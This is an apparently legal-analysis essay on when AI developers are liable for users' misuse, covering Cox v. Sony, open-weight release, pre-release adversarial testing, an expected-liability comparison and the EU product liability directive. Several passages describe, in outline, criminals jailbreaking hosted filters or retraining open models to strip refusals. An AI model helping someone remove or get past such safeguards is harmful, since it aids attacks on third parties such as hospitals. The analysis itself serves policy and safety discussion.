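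Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers, according to the National Law Review. In 2013 and 2014, a firm working for record companies traced shared songs to Cox accounts and notified Cox of 163,148 incidents of infringement (Cooley, *Supreme Court Confirms Limits on Contributory Liability for Copyright Infringement*, 2026). Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with polite warnings and ended with termination. In those two years it terminated 32 subscribers for infringement, or about one for every 5,100 notices. It also cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills, so it was clearly able to disconnect people. In an earlier case, a court had denied Cox the safe harbour because it had not reasonably implemented its policy on repeat infringers.

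A jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement and awarded $1 billion, slightly less than $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected vicarious liability because Cox earned the same flat monthly fee whether or not its subscribers infringed. Ochoa notes that most courts treat the ability to terminate access as sufficient control, so Cox would probably have lost the vicarious claim if the record companies had proved a financial benefit. The Fourth Circuit upheld contributory liability because Cox knew of specific repeat infringers, had traced them to their accounts, and kept serving them to avoid losing revenue.

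The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on 25 March 2026. Writing for seven justices, Thomas held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A plaintiff can prove that intent in just two ways:

- **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, as Grokster had.
- **A tailored service.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

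Cox had done neither. It had discouraged infringement with warnings, suspensions and some terminations, and people use internet access for many lawful purposes. Thomas reasoned that knowledge was not enough because the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and he was unwilling to go beyond the forms of liability that the Court had already recognised. In 1911 the Court had said that a seller is not liable merely for knowing about a buyer's unlawful plans and being indifferent to them, and it had said much the same about failing to prevent infringement in the Grokster footnote. The record companies argued that Congress would not have created safe harbours unless providers could be liable in cases like this one, but Thomas answered that the safe harbours only add defences.

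Ochoa objects that Thomas never dealt with the difference between a product and a service. Sony could not tell which buyers would misuse their video recorders, and it had no further dealings with them after the sale. A service provider has a continuing relationship with each customer and may learn that a particular one is infringing. The hard question is whether it must then cut that customer off. Under Cox, a company that can revoke access is in much the same position in copyright law as one that cannot.

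Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept aiding and abetting as a separate ground of liability. She explained that a court can sometimes infer the necessary intent when a defendant acts knowing that a consequence is substantially certain to follow.

In her view, Cox did not know enough to support that inference, because a notice identified a connection and not a person. After three notices about a family home, Cox would know that someone was substantially certain to use the connection to infringe again, but not whether that was a parent, a child or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Other connections served universities, hospitals, military bases and smaller internet companies with thousands of customers.

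Sotomayor also warned that internet providers no longer face a realistic prospect of liability, whatever they know and whether or not they act on it. Goldstein, in *Prof. Goldstein on Cox v. Sony (Excerpt from His Treatise)*, agrees with her that Congress had struck a balance and the majority upset it. *Getting Online Copyright Right* defends the majority, arguing that lower courts had confused the conditions of the safe harbours with the grounds for liability. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't answer Sotomayor's point about incentives. If a provider is safe from liability without a policy on repeat infringers, it has much less reason to enforce one.

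### How lower courts have applied Cox

In *The Cox Shock*, Guy Rub predicts that lower courts will find ways around the decision because they will not want companies that knowingly help infringers to escape all consequences. He expects some courts to expand vicarious liability by finding that a platform's design gives it supervisory power and that its business model gives it a financial benefit. That would make control more important in copyright law, even though the Supreme Court's decision appeared to make it less important.

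Six days after the Cox decision, a California federal court became the first to distinguish it. A photographer alleged that he had sent Twitter more than 100 notices about specific images and that it had done nothing. The court let his claims continue, reasoning that Cox, by contrast, had at least tried to discourage infringement, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026). If other courts agree, a provider will need some policy against infringement, but perhaps not a very effective one.

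The same article describes a ruling in May against the chip maker NVIDIA, whose toolkit for building AI models allegedly included scripts that downloaded a dataset containing pirated books. NVIDIA argued that the toolkit as a whole had many lawful uses. The judge considered the scripts alone, found it plausible that they had no lawful use, and let the claim proceed for now. By the same reasoning, a developer that offered a separate version of its model for writing malicious software could not defend that version by pointing to the ordinary uses of its main product.

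AI companies have begun to rely on Cox when copyright owners sue over what users generate. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) argues that a general-purpose AI tool is like internet access or a video recorder, so its provider should not be liable merely because some users infringe. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, asked a court in July to reject a contributory infringement claim on this basis, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). The film studios suing Midjourney reply that Cox still allows claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

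### Negligence claims against AI developers

The test in Cox does not directly apply to negligence claims. Thomas was interpreting a federal statute that does not mention secondary liability, and he took the limits from earlier copyright cases and patent law. Negligence is mostly judge-made state law and does not require bad intent, so Delana could sue the gun shop without showing that it intended her husband's death.

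Thomas's remark in Taamneh about cutting off customers is more useful to AI developers because it concerns duty. He was not deciding a negligence case, and state courts need not follow him. Still, a judge unsure whether to recognise a new duty will notice that the Supreme Court knew of no such duty for communication services, and that the athletes in Doe v. GTE could not find one either. These decisions count against the best-position theory, since each defendant could have cut off the wrongdoers. They also count against any version of the knowledge theory that covers every business able to close a customer's account.

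Their reasoning depends heavily on the fact that the defendants carried other people's material. Cox transmitted data that it had not written and did not read. But if a chatbot explains how to modify a weapon, the developer's own system has produced the explanation. Souter wrote in Grokster that active steps, such as instructing people how to infringe, show intent. A chatbot's answer is weaker evidence of its developer's intent, because the developer may have tried and failed to train it to refuse. The risk-creation theory, however, does not require such intent.

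API developers also usually know more than Cox did. Cox had an IP address and a list of songs, while OpenAI had the text of the conversations and, in the Tumbler Ridge case, employees who read some of them. Even when a family shares a ChatGPT account, what a user writes will often show who is writing. Wrongly cutting off a user also does less harm. Ochoa regards disconnection as a disproportionate penalty for alleged copyright infringement because internet access has become a practical necessity. Few people depend that much on a particular chatbot, and someone who loses an account can usually find another service.

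The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs would have difficulty under Sotomayor's approach even if California courts adopted it for aiding and abetting. Reviewers may have thought a threat credible without believing that an attack was substantially certain. Jane Doe's facts fit better because, when she wrote to OpenAI, the man had allegedly been using ChatGPT for months to produce reports about her, and more were very likely if his account stayed open. But OpenAI could not have concluded from those reports alone that he would threaten her life.

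Trademark law is closer to the rule these plaintiffs want. Under Inwood v. Ives (1982), a company is liable if it continues to supply its product to someone it knows or has reason to know is infringing a trademark. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit extended the rule to services, but only if the company directly controls and monitors the means the infringer uses. An API developer could meet that condition, unlike an open-weight developer. Ochoa expects defendants to use Cox to attack Inwood, so the rule may not last. For now, it shows that courts can require a service to stop supplying a known wrongdoer without requiring it to supervise all its users.

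The same records can help a defendant against a claim based on intent but hurt it against a negligence claim. Cox used its warnings and suspensions to show that it had not encouraged infringement, and that was enough to defeat a claim based on intent. OpenAI's reported 1,800 refusals could similarly help it against the aiding and abetting claim, but plaintiffs alleging negligence can cite them as warning signs that it missed.

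## Open-weight release: responsibility when control is given up

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot close a user's account or read logs of what the user does. Victims of misuse therefore cannot argue that the developer ignored a warning about a particular user or restored his access. Their main argument has to be the risk-creation theory, under which publishing the model was itself careless. A Florida case about anthrax is a good first test of that theory because the defendants there also said they could not control the criminal.

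### United States v. Stevens

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to Florida, New York and Washington. Robert Stevens, who worked for a media company in Boca Raton, inhaled the spores and died. His widow, Maureen Stevens, sued the federal government and the Battelle Memorial Institute, a private research organisation. She alleged that the anthrax had come from their laboratories and that neither had guarded it properly. She also alleged that samples had gone missing from an army laboratory in Maryland as early as 1992, and that Battelle had hired people to work with anthrax without checking their backgrounds.

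The government argued, as an open-weight developer would, that it owed no duty to a stranger and had neither the duty nor the ability to control the unknown person who took and mailed the anthrax. Stevens replied that an activity that foreseeably endangers the public must be carried out with care, and that she was not complaining about a failure to control a criminal. A federal appeals court asked the Florida Supreme Court whether a laboratory owes the public such a duty, and the court agreed with Stevens in *United States of America v. Maureen Stevens* (2008).

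Florida law ordinarily requires people whose conduct creates a "foreseeable zone of risk" to take reasonable care, and more care when the risk is greater. The government objected that the claim concerned an omission, and that any plaintiff can redescribe an omission as an act. The court answered that the laboratories had chosen to work with anthrax and that poor security, if proved, had left Robert Stevens in more danger than before. Stapleton also decides whether someone has created a risk by asking whether they left others in more danger than before. Because the court found an affirmative act, it did not require a special relationship with the killer or the victim.

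The ruling only let the case continue. Stevens still had to prove where the anthrax came from, and no jury decided that question because the government settled for $2.5 million in 2011. Florida also relies more on foreseeability than some other states do. The New York judges in Hamilton declined to find a duty to strangers on that basis.

The reasoning in Stevens ought to cover the publication of weights, although the case fits their theft better. Ramakrishnan cites it in discussing a developer that stores a dangerous model carelessly and lets an insider steal it. It would be strange if a developer owed the public a duty when it let one person steal the weights but not when it made them available to everyone. Publication is also more obviously an act than careless storage is.

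It would be much harder to show that the publisher was careless. Keeping weights private deprives every lawful user of them, whereas better locks on a laboratory take nothing from the public, since nobody benefits when anthrax gets out. The Florida judges also stressed that anthrax poses a "virtually unparalleled risk", which is not true of most models, though a few may be getting closer. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models had become able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Publishing the weights of a model like that would resemble Stevens much more than publishing an ordinary chatbot would.

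### Printable gun files

Design files for 3D-printed guns, like model weights, cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them. On 6 February 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and San Francisco's city attorney announced a suit against two Florida companies, Gatalog Foundation and CTRLPew, and three men who hold posts at the companies (California Attorney General, *Ghost Gun Crackdown*, 2026).

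The California Attorney General's complaint in *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al.* alleges that the defendants' websites lead visitors to code and instructions for more than 150 designs of guns and banned accessories. According to the complaint, state investigators downloaded the files for one design on a computer in San Francisco, then printed and assembled a working Glock-style handgun in about eight and a half hours. A suitable printer costs about $200. The finished gun has no serial number, and its maker never goes through a background check.

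California police reported recovering 26 such "ghost guns" in 2015 and an average of more than 11,000 a year from 2021 to 2025. The comparison overstates the problem with printed guns, because the later figure covers every kind of home-made gun and, for the last two years, devices that convert guns to automatic fire. The complaint also alleges that the gun used to kill Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, in 2024 was based on a design that Gatalog's predecessor first released.

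The state is suing under statute rather than for negligence. Since 2023 California has banned distributing this code to people who have no licence to make guns, and since 1 January 2026 it has also banned knowingly, wilfully or recklessly helping or promoting the unlawful manufacture of guns. Bonta therefore does not need to establish a duty of care or trace a file to a shooting, and it is no defence that the distributors cannot control who prints what. They break the first law as soon as they give the files to someone without a licence. The suit is weak evidence of what negligence law requires from someone who publishes dangerous information, but it shows how a legislature can regulate publication directly. The exception for licensed makers also resembles structured release of a model, since it gives vetted people access that the public does not have.

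CTRLPew sued Bonta within a week. It argued that he was unlawfully discouraging speech, because the guides, photographs and design files linked from its site are "expressive works and technical instructions" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge*, 2026). Both sides' claims were untested at that point.

Older cases suggest the free-speech defence is serious but limited. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that computer code is speech, but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. In Rice v. Paladin Enterprises (1997), another federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals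 to use the book.

An AI developer could rely on the same defence, probably with less success on the first point. Unlike a gun-printing guide, which people can read and learn from, a model's billions of weights are unreadable to people and useful mainly because a computer can run them. The developer has a better argument about intent. Publishing a general-purpose model for research and business shows a very different intent from that of the publisher in Rice, and courts may hesitate to let a jury punish the developer for publishing carelessly.

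### Should a developer that cannot monitor users answer for them?

Ramakrishnan cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng as one of those in the industry who oppose any liability for misuse. Ng wrote in 2024 that liability should attach only to "specific implementations of technologies designed to meet particular customer needs". His argument would also protect an API developer, because it depends on the model being general and not on the loss of control. Other defenders of open models worry more about whether such models will survive. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* lists reforms that it says would chill open development at the frontier, including efforts in California, New York and three other states to codify or expand developers' liability for misuse or modification.

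A developer can also argue that liability would be unfair, because the law requires reasonable precautions and an open-weight developer can take almost none after publication. This is a good defence to a claim about what the developer failed to do later, but not to a claim about the decision to publish. Similarly, a driver who removes his own brakes cannot defend a collision by saying that he had no way to stop. The comparison is unfair to developers in that publishing weights, unlike removing brakes, helps many people. But a developer who relies on that benefit is arguing that publication was consistent with reasonable care, and its inability to monitor users is no longer relevant.

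Another position is that liability should follow control, so that the developer answers for its choices up to publication and whoever hosts or retrains the model is responsible after that. One of Ramakrishnan's examples supports part of this. A developer gives a university a copy of its weights, the university carelessly retrains them to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. The university should perhaps be liable, but it is hard to see why the developer should be, unless it had reason to expect the carelessness. Public Knowledge (2024), an American group that campaigns on technology policy, likewise urged regulators to consider when it is best to target developers, deployers or bad actors.

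This works well when there is a competent party further down the chain. A company that hosts an open model and ignores a warning about a customer is in the same position as OpenAI in Doe's case, whoever trained the model. It works badly when a criminal runs the model at home. Nobody else has control over him by then, and he is unlikely to have the money to compensate a hospital. If only later control counted, the developer's duty would be weakest where it had left the public least protected.

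In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) attacks the assumption that openness deserves special treatment, tracing it to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from being sued for carelessness. People who donate code or models to the public may be generous and do a lot of good, but in Choi's view the ordinary reasons for requiring care still apply. A longer article by Choi compares donated code to donated food and blood. A donor's charitable purpose made no difference to liability at common law, and legislatures later added limited safe harbours. The federal statute on donated food, for instance, protects people who give in good faith against claims of ordinary negligence but not gross negligence.

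The analogy is persuasive about defects. Free soup can poison someone as easily as restaurant soup, and a security hole can expose users of a free program just as it can users of a paid one. The analogy is less persuasive about misuse, because contaminated food hurts the person who eats it, while a criminal who downloads a working model hurts somebody else on purpose. Choi's argument shows that a gift can create a duty, but it does not address the separate policy argument that judges should protect ordinary, useful transactions from trials about what strangers did afterwards.

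Ramakrishnan deals with that argument more directly. Negligence covers risky activity by default, including open release, though a court might make an exception for policy reasons. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges may need to dismiss many weak misuse claims early, so that fear of litigation does not lead developers to withhold useful capabilities. This seems the best account of current law, and it is consistent with Stevens and section 7 of the Restatement. On this account, a developer that wants a no-duty ruling has to show that open release is valuable enough to need protection from juries. Giving up control is not a reason for such a ruling, just as it did not protect Grokster from liability.

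### Free releases and product liability

Victims of a dangerous product often prefer to sue for product liability rather than negligence, because some product liability claims do not require proof that the manufacturer was careless. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. A federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot as one in Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), but a California judge ruled in 2023 that social media platforms were not products.

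Ramakrishnan points out that even if models are products, product liability applies only to someone in the business of selling or otherwise distributing them. A company that publishes weights for free to increase demand for something it sells, such as computing services, is arguably distributing them commercially, because the Restatement on product liability includes people who hand out products to promote other commercial activity. A university or a group of volunteers that publishes a model with no such motive almost certainly falls outside the rule. The European Union's new directive contains a similar exemption for open-source software.

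Courts could extend product liability to free releases, but they would then have to decide how to treat everyone else who passes the model on, because product liability reaches every business in the chain of distribution. Ramakrishnan imagines a hobbyist who downloads a defective model and builds it into a free application. If the developer's free release counts as distribution, so does the hobbyist's, even though he could hardly have found the defect.

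A stranger injured by misuse also has difficulty proving that the model's design was defective. The plaintiff usually has to point to a safer alternative, and a model that competently follows a criminal's instructions may be working as designed. If nobody knows how to build an open model whose safeguards survive retraining, no safer alternative exists. American courts rarely find a product defective in that situation unless it has very little social value. A negligence claim avoids this problem because the court can examine how the developer tested the model and why it decided to release it.

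### What care can mean before release

An open-weight developer can act only before it publishes the model, so a jury has to decide what it should have done by then. To be useful, pre-release testing has to cover a version deliberately retrained to be dangerous, as well as the version the developer releases.

In a 2025 study, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make its gpt-oss models. Its researchers retrained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, with web browsing for the biology tasks. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its high-risk threshold. At most, it added slightly to the biological capabilities of existing open models. OpenAI then published the weights. Results like these are good evidence that a developer took reasonable care, and a developer that never ran such tests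 would have trouble explaining why it had not.

Tests of this kind cannot find the limit of what a model can do. A little retraining or better tools can raise performance considerably, and Ramakrishnan notes that the best ways to draw out a model's capabilities may become clear only after release. An open-weight developer cannot respond to such a discovery, so it has a reason to leave a margin for error, for example by assuming that outsiders will do somewhat better than its own testers did.

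Filtering the training data goes further than refusal training because it tries to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, rather than leaving it there for someone to recover. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out documents about dangerous biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of the missing material, and filtering did not reduce their other abilities. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so an attacker with a search tool could get round part of the protection.

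Those results are more encouraging than Ramakrishnan's assessment that research on safeguards for open models has not yet succeeded and perhaps never will. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, since a relatively small body of specialist writing covers the most dangerous biology, while attackers and defenders of computer systems need largely the same knowledge. Filtering also has to happen before training begins, so a developer that decides to publish its weights only after training has missed the chance, and a plaintiff could argue that it should have planned ahead.

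A developer can also delay release by offering a model through an API for some months, studying how people try to misuse it, and then deciding whether to publish the weights. The delay gives defenders time as well. In April 2026, when Anthropic was withholding a model with exceptional hacking ability from the public, its co-founder Jack Clark predicted that open models from China would have the same ability within a year and a half. If Clark was right, keeping the weights private could only postpone the danger, but it left time to repair a lot of vulnerable software.

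The most drastic precaution is never to release the model's weights, and scholars disagree about whether negligence law can require it. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence concerns how carefully people carry out an activity, so courts cannot find someone negligent for choosing to do something dangerous if no further precaution was available. He therefore favours strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have long held that some things are too dangerous to do at all. In Lance v. Wyeth (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. An English judge similarly said in 1951 that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk.

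Ramakrishnan is right that a court could find the release of a model negligent in itself. But Lance sets a high bar if courts apply it literally, because almost any general-purpose model has many harmless users. Victims will usually do better with a narrower claim, for example that the developer should have filtered its data or waited to release the model until it had tested a retrained version.

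### Logs, downloads and proof

The hospital from the opening example would need to prove which model wrote the program that locked its files. An API developer's logs may show this, but a downloaded model may leave no record except on the criminal's computer, and the police may never find him. Ramakrishnan concludes that the law gives a developer a reason to choose the more dangerous way of releasing its model, because victims have to prove causation and open release makes that harder.

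An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Misuse of a certain model would cause $100 million of harm. The chance of such misuse is 1 percent if the developer offers the model through an API and 2 percent if it publishes the weights. A victim could prove which model the criminal had used in 80 percent of API cases but only 10 percent of open-weight cases. A jury would find the developer negligent 30 percent of the time for API access and 60 percent of the time for open release. The developer's expected liability is

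harm × chance of misuse × chance of proving which model × chance of a negligence finding.

The developer's expected liability is $100 million × 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.3 = $240,000 for API access and $100 million × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.6 = $120,000 for open release. Publishing the weights therefore halves the developer's expected liability even though it doubles the expected harm.

| | API access | Open-weight release |
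|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected liability for negligence | $240,000 | $120,000 |
| Expected liability if victims need not prove negligence | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected liability for negligence if victims could always prove which model | $300,000 | $1,200,000 |

In this example, open release costs the developer less than API access until victims can prove which model the criminal used in 20 percent of cases, at which point both cost $240,000. Even if courts fully accepted the risk-creation theory and juries found every open release negligent, the developer's expected liability would rise only to $200,000, still less than API access would cost.

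The third row of figures supports Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence over strict liability. Under strict liability, where victims do not have to prove carelessness, API access would cost a developer four times as much as open release, compared with twice as much under negligence. Negligence partly offsets the advantage open release gains from leaving no records, because a jury can hold the riskier choice against the developer. Strict liability has no such offset, and open release would remain cheaper until victims could identify the model in 40 percent of cases.

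The example leaves out some of the API income a developer gives up by publishing its weights, and any concern it has for its reputation or for the people who would be hurt. For a large company, these may matter far more than $120,000. The example also treats the API developer's records as fixed, but the company decides how long to keep them. If it deleted its logs sooner and the chance of proof fell from 80 to 40 percent, its expected liability would fall to $120,000, the same as for open release. Many users would welcome shorter retention for privacy reasons, so a court could not easily treat it as an attempt to avoid liability.

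This may be part of the reason the early lawsuits have been about hosted chatbots. The tort suits that Ramakrishnan gives as examples are against Character.AI, OpenAI or xAI, over services the companies run themselves. None is against an open-weight developer over what someone did with a downloaded model, but these are only examples, so such a suit may exist. Other explanations are that the most popular chatbots are hosted and that families who sue can usually find the conversations on a relative's phone or computer.

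### Making open release bear more of its cost

Courts can make causation easier to prove, and Ramakrishnan describes several ways they have done so. When a company fails to warn of a danger, many courts let a jury presume that the victim would have heeded a proper warning. In Zuchowicz v. United States (1998), a federal appeals court went further, holding that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

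These rules would help a hospital that could not show what the criminal would have done without the model, but only if it knew which model he had used. In Zuchowicz, the defendant was known, and the doubt was about whether its carelessness had caused the injury. If the hospital could not identify the model, courts would also be unlikely to divide the damages among developers by market share, an approach the gun plaintiffs tried without success.

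Courts could also, in theory, award larger damages. If victims can prove their case only one time in ten, multiplying the damages by ten would make developers pay the full cost of the harm they carelessly cause. In the example, doubling the award for open release would remove its advantage. But American courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in State Farm v. Campbell (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss will be constitutional. Multiplying damages also achieves little in a catastrophe, because the harm may already exceed everything the developer owns.

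Regulators could enforce some duties more effectively before anyone is hurt. A regulator that requires tests on a retrained version of a model can check whether the developer did them without finding a criminal or a log. For the same reason, California could sue over printable guns without identifying a shooter. Ramakrishnan concludes that AI urgently needs regulation of this kind, partly because liability alone discourages companies from investigating dangers that a plaintiff could later say they knew about.

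Passing specified tests could also earn a developer some protection from liability. In its 2024 comment, Public Knowledge discussed a safe harbour for open models based on certification and testing. Such a scheme would answer the complaint that developers cannot predict what a jury will think years later. The choice of tests would be very important, because developers would have little reason to look for dangers the tests did not cover. Limits like those on the protection for donated food would help, so that a developer who knew of a serious danger and published anyway could not use the certificate as a defence.

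### The benefits of openness

All these remedies would discourage some releases, including some that would have done more good than harm. Open models allow outside audits and safety research, and they make it harder for a few companies to dominate the market. The American cybersecurity agency CISA wrote in 2024 that security experts generally thought the benefits to defenders of openly published security tools outweighed the harm, since many attackers would get tools anyway. Ramakrishnan thinks similar reasoning may justify publishing even a model with strong hacking abilities once such models are common, though how AI affects the balance between attack and defence is still uncertain.

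Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) are more ambivalent about openness. It lets start-ups and independent researchers take part in AI development and oversight, but large technology companies can use it to entrench their own power, and rival countries can use it to save years of work. They also reject the idea that a model is simply open or closed, which they think policymakers inherited from debates about software. That criticism applies to negligence law too, because a jury that compares only full publication and total secrecy will miss the choices in between, such as structured release, which might preserve much of the benefit with less risk.

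Negligence law can take these benefits into account, but courts may weigh them poorly because they hear from the injured person and not from the researchers and small businesses that gained from the model. Judges can correct for this by using comment h to block claims against open release as a whole, while still allowing a claim that a developer released the model after its own staff had found that a retrained version was dangerous.

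Foreign competition complicates the argument for withholding. Some of the leading open models come from Chinese developers, and an American hospital would find it difficult to sue one and even harder to collect damages. If liability stopped American companies from publishing while foreign models remained free to download, criminals would switch to the foreign models, and the United States would lose the benefits of its own releases without becoming much safer. A rule that requires testing has less of this problem because it adds to the cost of an American release but seldom prevents one. Hospitals and other likely targets could also learn from the results what they will have to defend against, including when a foreign model has the same capability.

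## Laws that tie responsibility to control: the EU directive and American bills

The European Union has defined control in legislation, while American courts have had to piece together its meaning from cases about therapists, gun makers and file-sharing services. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), manufacturers are liable for defective products, including software, and a manufacturer has fewer defences if it can still update its software after release. A directive requires the EU's 27 member states to pass matching national laws. This one covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs older ones.

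A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered one of the listed kinds of damage, and that the defect caused it. The listed kinds are death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. She does not have to show that the manufacturer owed her a duty of care or was careless. Only people can claim, not companies. The hospital in the opening example could therefore not use the directive to recover the cost of its locked files. A patient could claim if she suffered brain damage because doctors could not open her scans for several hours.

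### Software, weights and answers

The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, help courts interpret it. In the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), they treat software, including AI systems, as a product whether people store it on a device or access it through the cloud. An API developer therefore cannot avoid the directive by arguing that it supplies a service rather than a product, an argument that helped GTE in Chicago.

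Information is not a product, however, and the recitals give e-books, media files and "the mere source code of software" as examples. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the 1985 directive, that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A reader had followed its tip to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. An AI developer could argue that a chatbot's instructions are information of the same kind. The product is probably the system that generates the answers, but no court has settled this. Published weights raise a similar question because they are a file of numbers, but they function as a program when a computer runs them, so they resemble finished software more than source code.

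### What "manufacturer's control" means

Under Article 4, a manufacturer has control if it can supply updates or upgrades for the product, directly or through someone else. It also has control over components and modifications that it adds itself, or that others add with its authorisation or consent. The definition concerns only power over the product, whereas the relationship and knowledge theories depend on a developer's power over a person or his account.

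This kind of control extends the period for which a manufacturer is responsible for a product's safety. Ordinarily, a court judges the product as it was when it went on the market, and the manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose later. If the manufacturer keeps control, the court also considers the product as it was when that control ended. The manufacturer then cannot use the late-defect defence if the defect came from its software, an update, a connected digital service, a substantial modification, or the lack of an update needed for safety. Control can also weaken a separate defence, for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, because the relevant knowledge may include whatever scientists learned while the manufacturer could still change the product.

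The directive's recitals state that it "does not impose any obligation to provide updates", although its rule on missing updates comes close to a duty to keep software safe. A manufacturer may stop updating its software, and is liable only if the missing update leaves the product defective and someone is hurt. The recitals discuss this rule mainly in connection with cybersecurity weaknesses. They also state that a manufacturer is not liable if it supplied an update and the product's owner failed to install it.

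### Why misuse alone is not a defect

Under the EU directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A murder with a kitchen knife does not show that the knife was defective. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use, which the recitals extend to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration or the behaviour of children. In explaining when courts may presume a defect, the recitals also describe foreseeable use as resulting from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Extortion does not fit that description because it is unlawful, even though it is predictable.

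The patient therefore needs to find a flaw in the model or its safeguards. A breach of safety law would help her, because courts must presume that a product is defective if it fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce certain large-scale risks, but it is unsettled whether those obligations count as product safety requirements.

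Once a claimant proves that a defect helped cause her injury, the criminal's involvement matters much less. Under Article 13 of the EU directive, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party also caused the damage. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a security weakness. The crime itself does not count as a defect, but the manufacturer cannot use it as an excuse for a defect that already existed. An American defendant can still try to argue that a deliberate crime broke the causal chain.

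### The same crime with a hosted model

Suppose a company launches a hosted model in January 2027. In June an update accidentally switches off the filter that blocks malicious code, and in August the extortionist uses the model to write the program that locks the hospital's files.

The injured patient has a good claim. The public can expect a company not to disable a safeguard by mistake. The company controlled the update, so it cannot argue that the model was safe in January, and the criminal's role does not reduce the company's liability. The patient still has to prove causation. But once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply.

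If the filter was working in August and the man got past it with a new jailbreak, his success would not prove a defect, just as a burglary does not prove that a lock was defective. The claim would be stronger if the jailbreak had been public for months and the company had done nothing, because the patient could then argue that the model lacked an update necessary for safety.

A claim based on the company's failure to close the man's account would be harder to make. A ban changes who can use the product without changing the product, and the directive does not apply to "services as such". The main complaint about Tumbler Ridge, that people at OpenAI chose not to call the police, would fit the directive even less well. In Europe, a victim with that complaint would mostly have to rely on national laws about fault, which the directive leaves in place.

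### The same crime with a downloaded model

Now suppose the company published the weights in January and the man retrained his copy to remove its refusals. The patient could argue that the model was defective from the start because anyone could remove its safeguards. The company would reply that the public does not expect an open model's refusals to survive deliberate retraining, and that the danger arose when the man altered his copy. The company would probably win unless the model was so dangerous without its refusals that the public was entitled to expect that nobody would release it. The patient could obtain the company's test records, but she might never learn which model the man had used.

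The company may still have control in the directive's sense. It can publish a corrected version at any time, which on a literal reading is "the ability to supply software updates". It might then be liable for a missing safety fix even though it cannot monitor users or cut them off. In practice, publishing the fix would probably be enough, because the recitals excuse a manufacturer when the owner does not install an update, and the extortionist would not install it.

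Under the directive, control includes consenting to other people's modifications, and an open licence permits everyone to modify the model. If that permission counts as consent, the retrained copy was still within the company's control, and the company could not argue that the defect arose later. It would be responsible for changes it had no power to prevent. Courts will probably resist this reading. According to the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to other people's components merely by making it technically possible to connect them or by failing to prohibit them. But a licence gives express permission, so a cautious developer might exclude the removal of safeguards from the licence.

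The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The result resembles the American one. A university that published a model for research would normally be exempt, but a company that published the same file to attract cloud customers probably would not be. The recitals treat products as commercial even when they are supplied free as part of a sponsoring campaign. So the exemption depends more on the developer's business than on whether the developer can still control the model.

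Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. A start-up that retrained an open model and sold access to it could therefore be liable, but a volunteer who posted an "uncensored" copy for free would not be, because the volunteer was not acting commercially. If the extortionist used the volunteer's copy, the patient might have nobody to sue under the directive except the original company, which would blame the volunteer.

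If a model's manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU is also liable. For a hosted model, this may give a victim someone nearer to sue. It is unclear whether anyone counts as the importer of a model file that users download directly from a foreign website.

### Which countries have passed the rules

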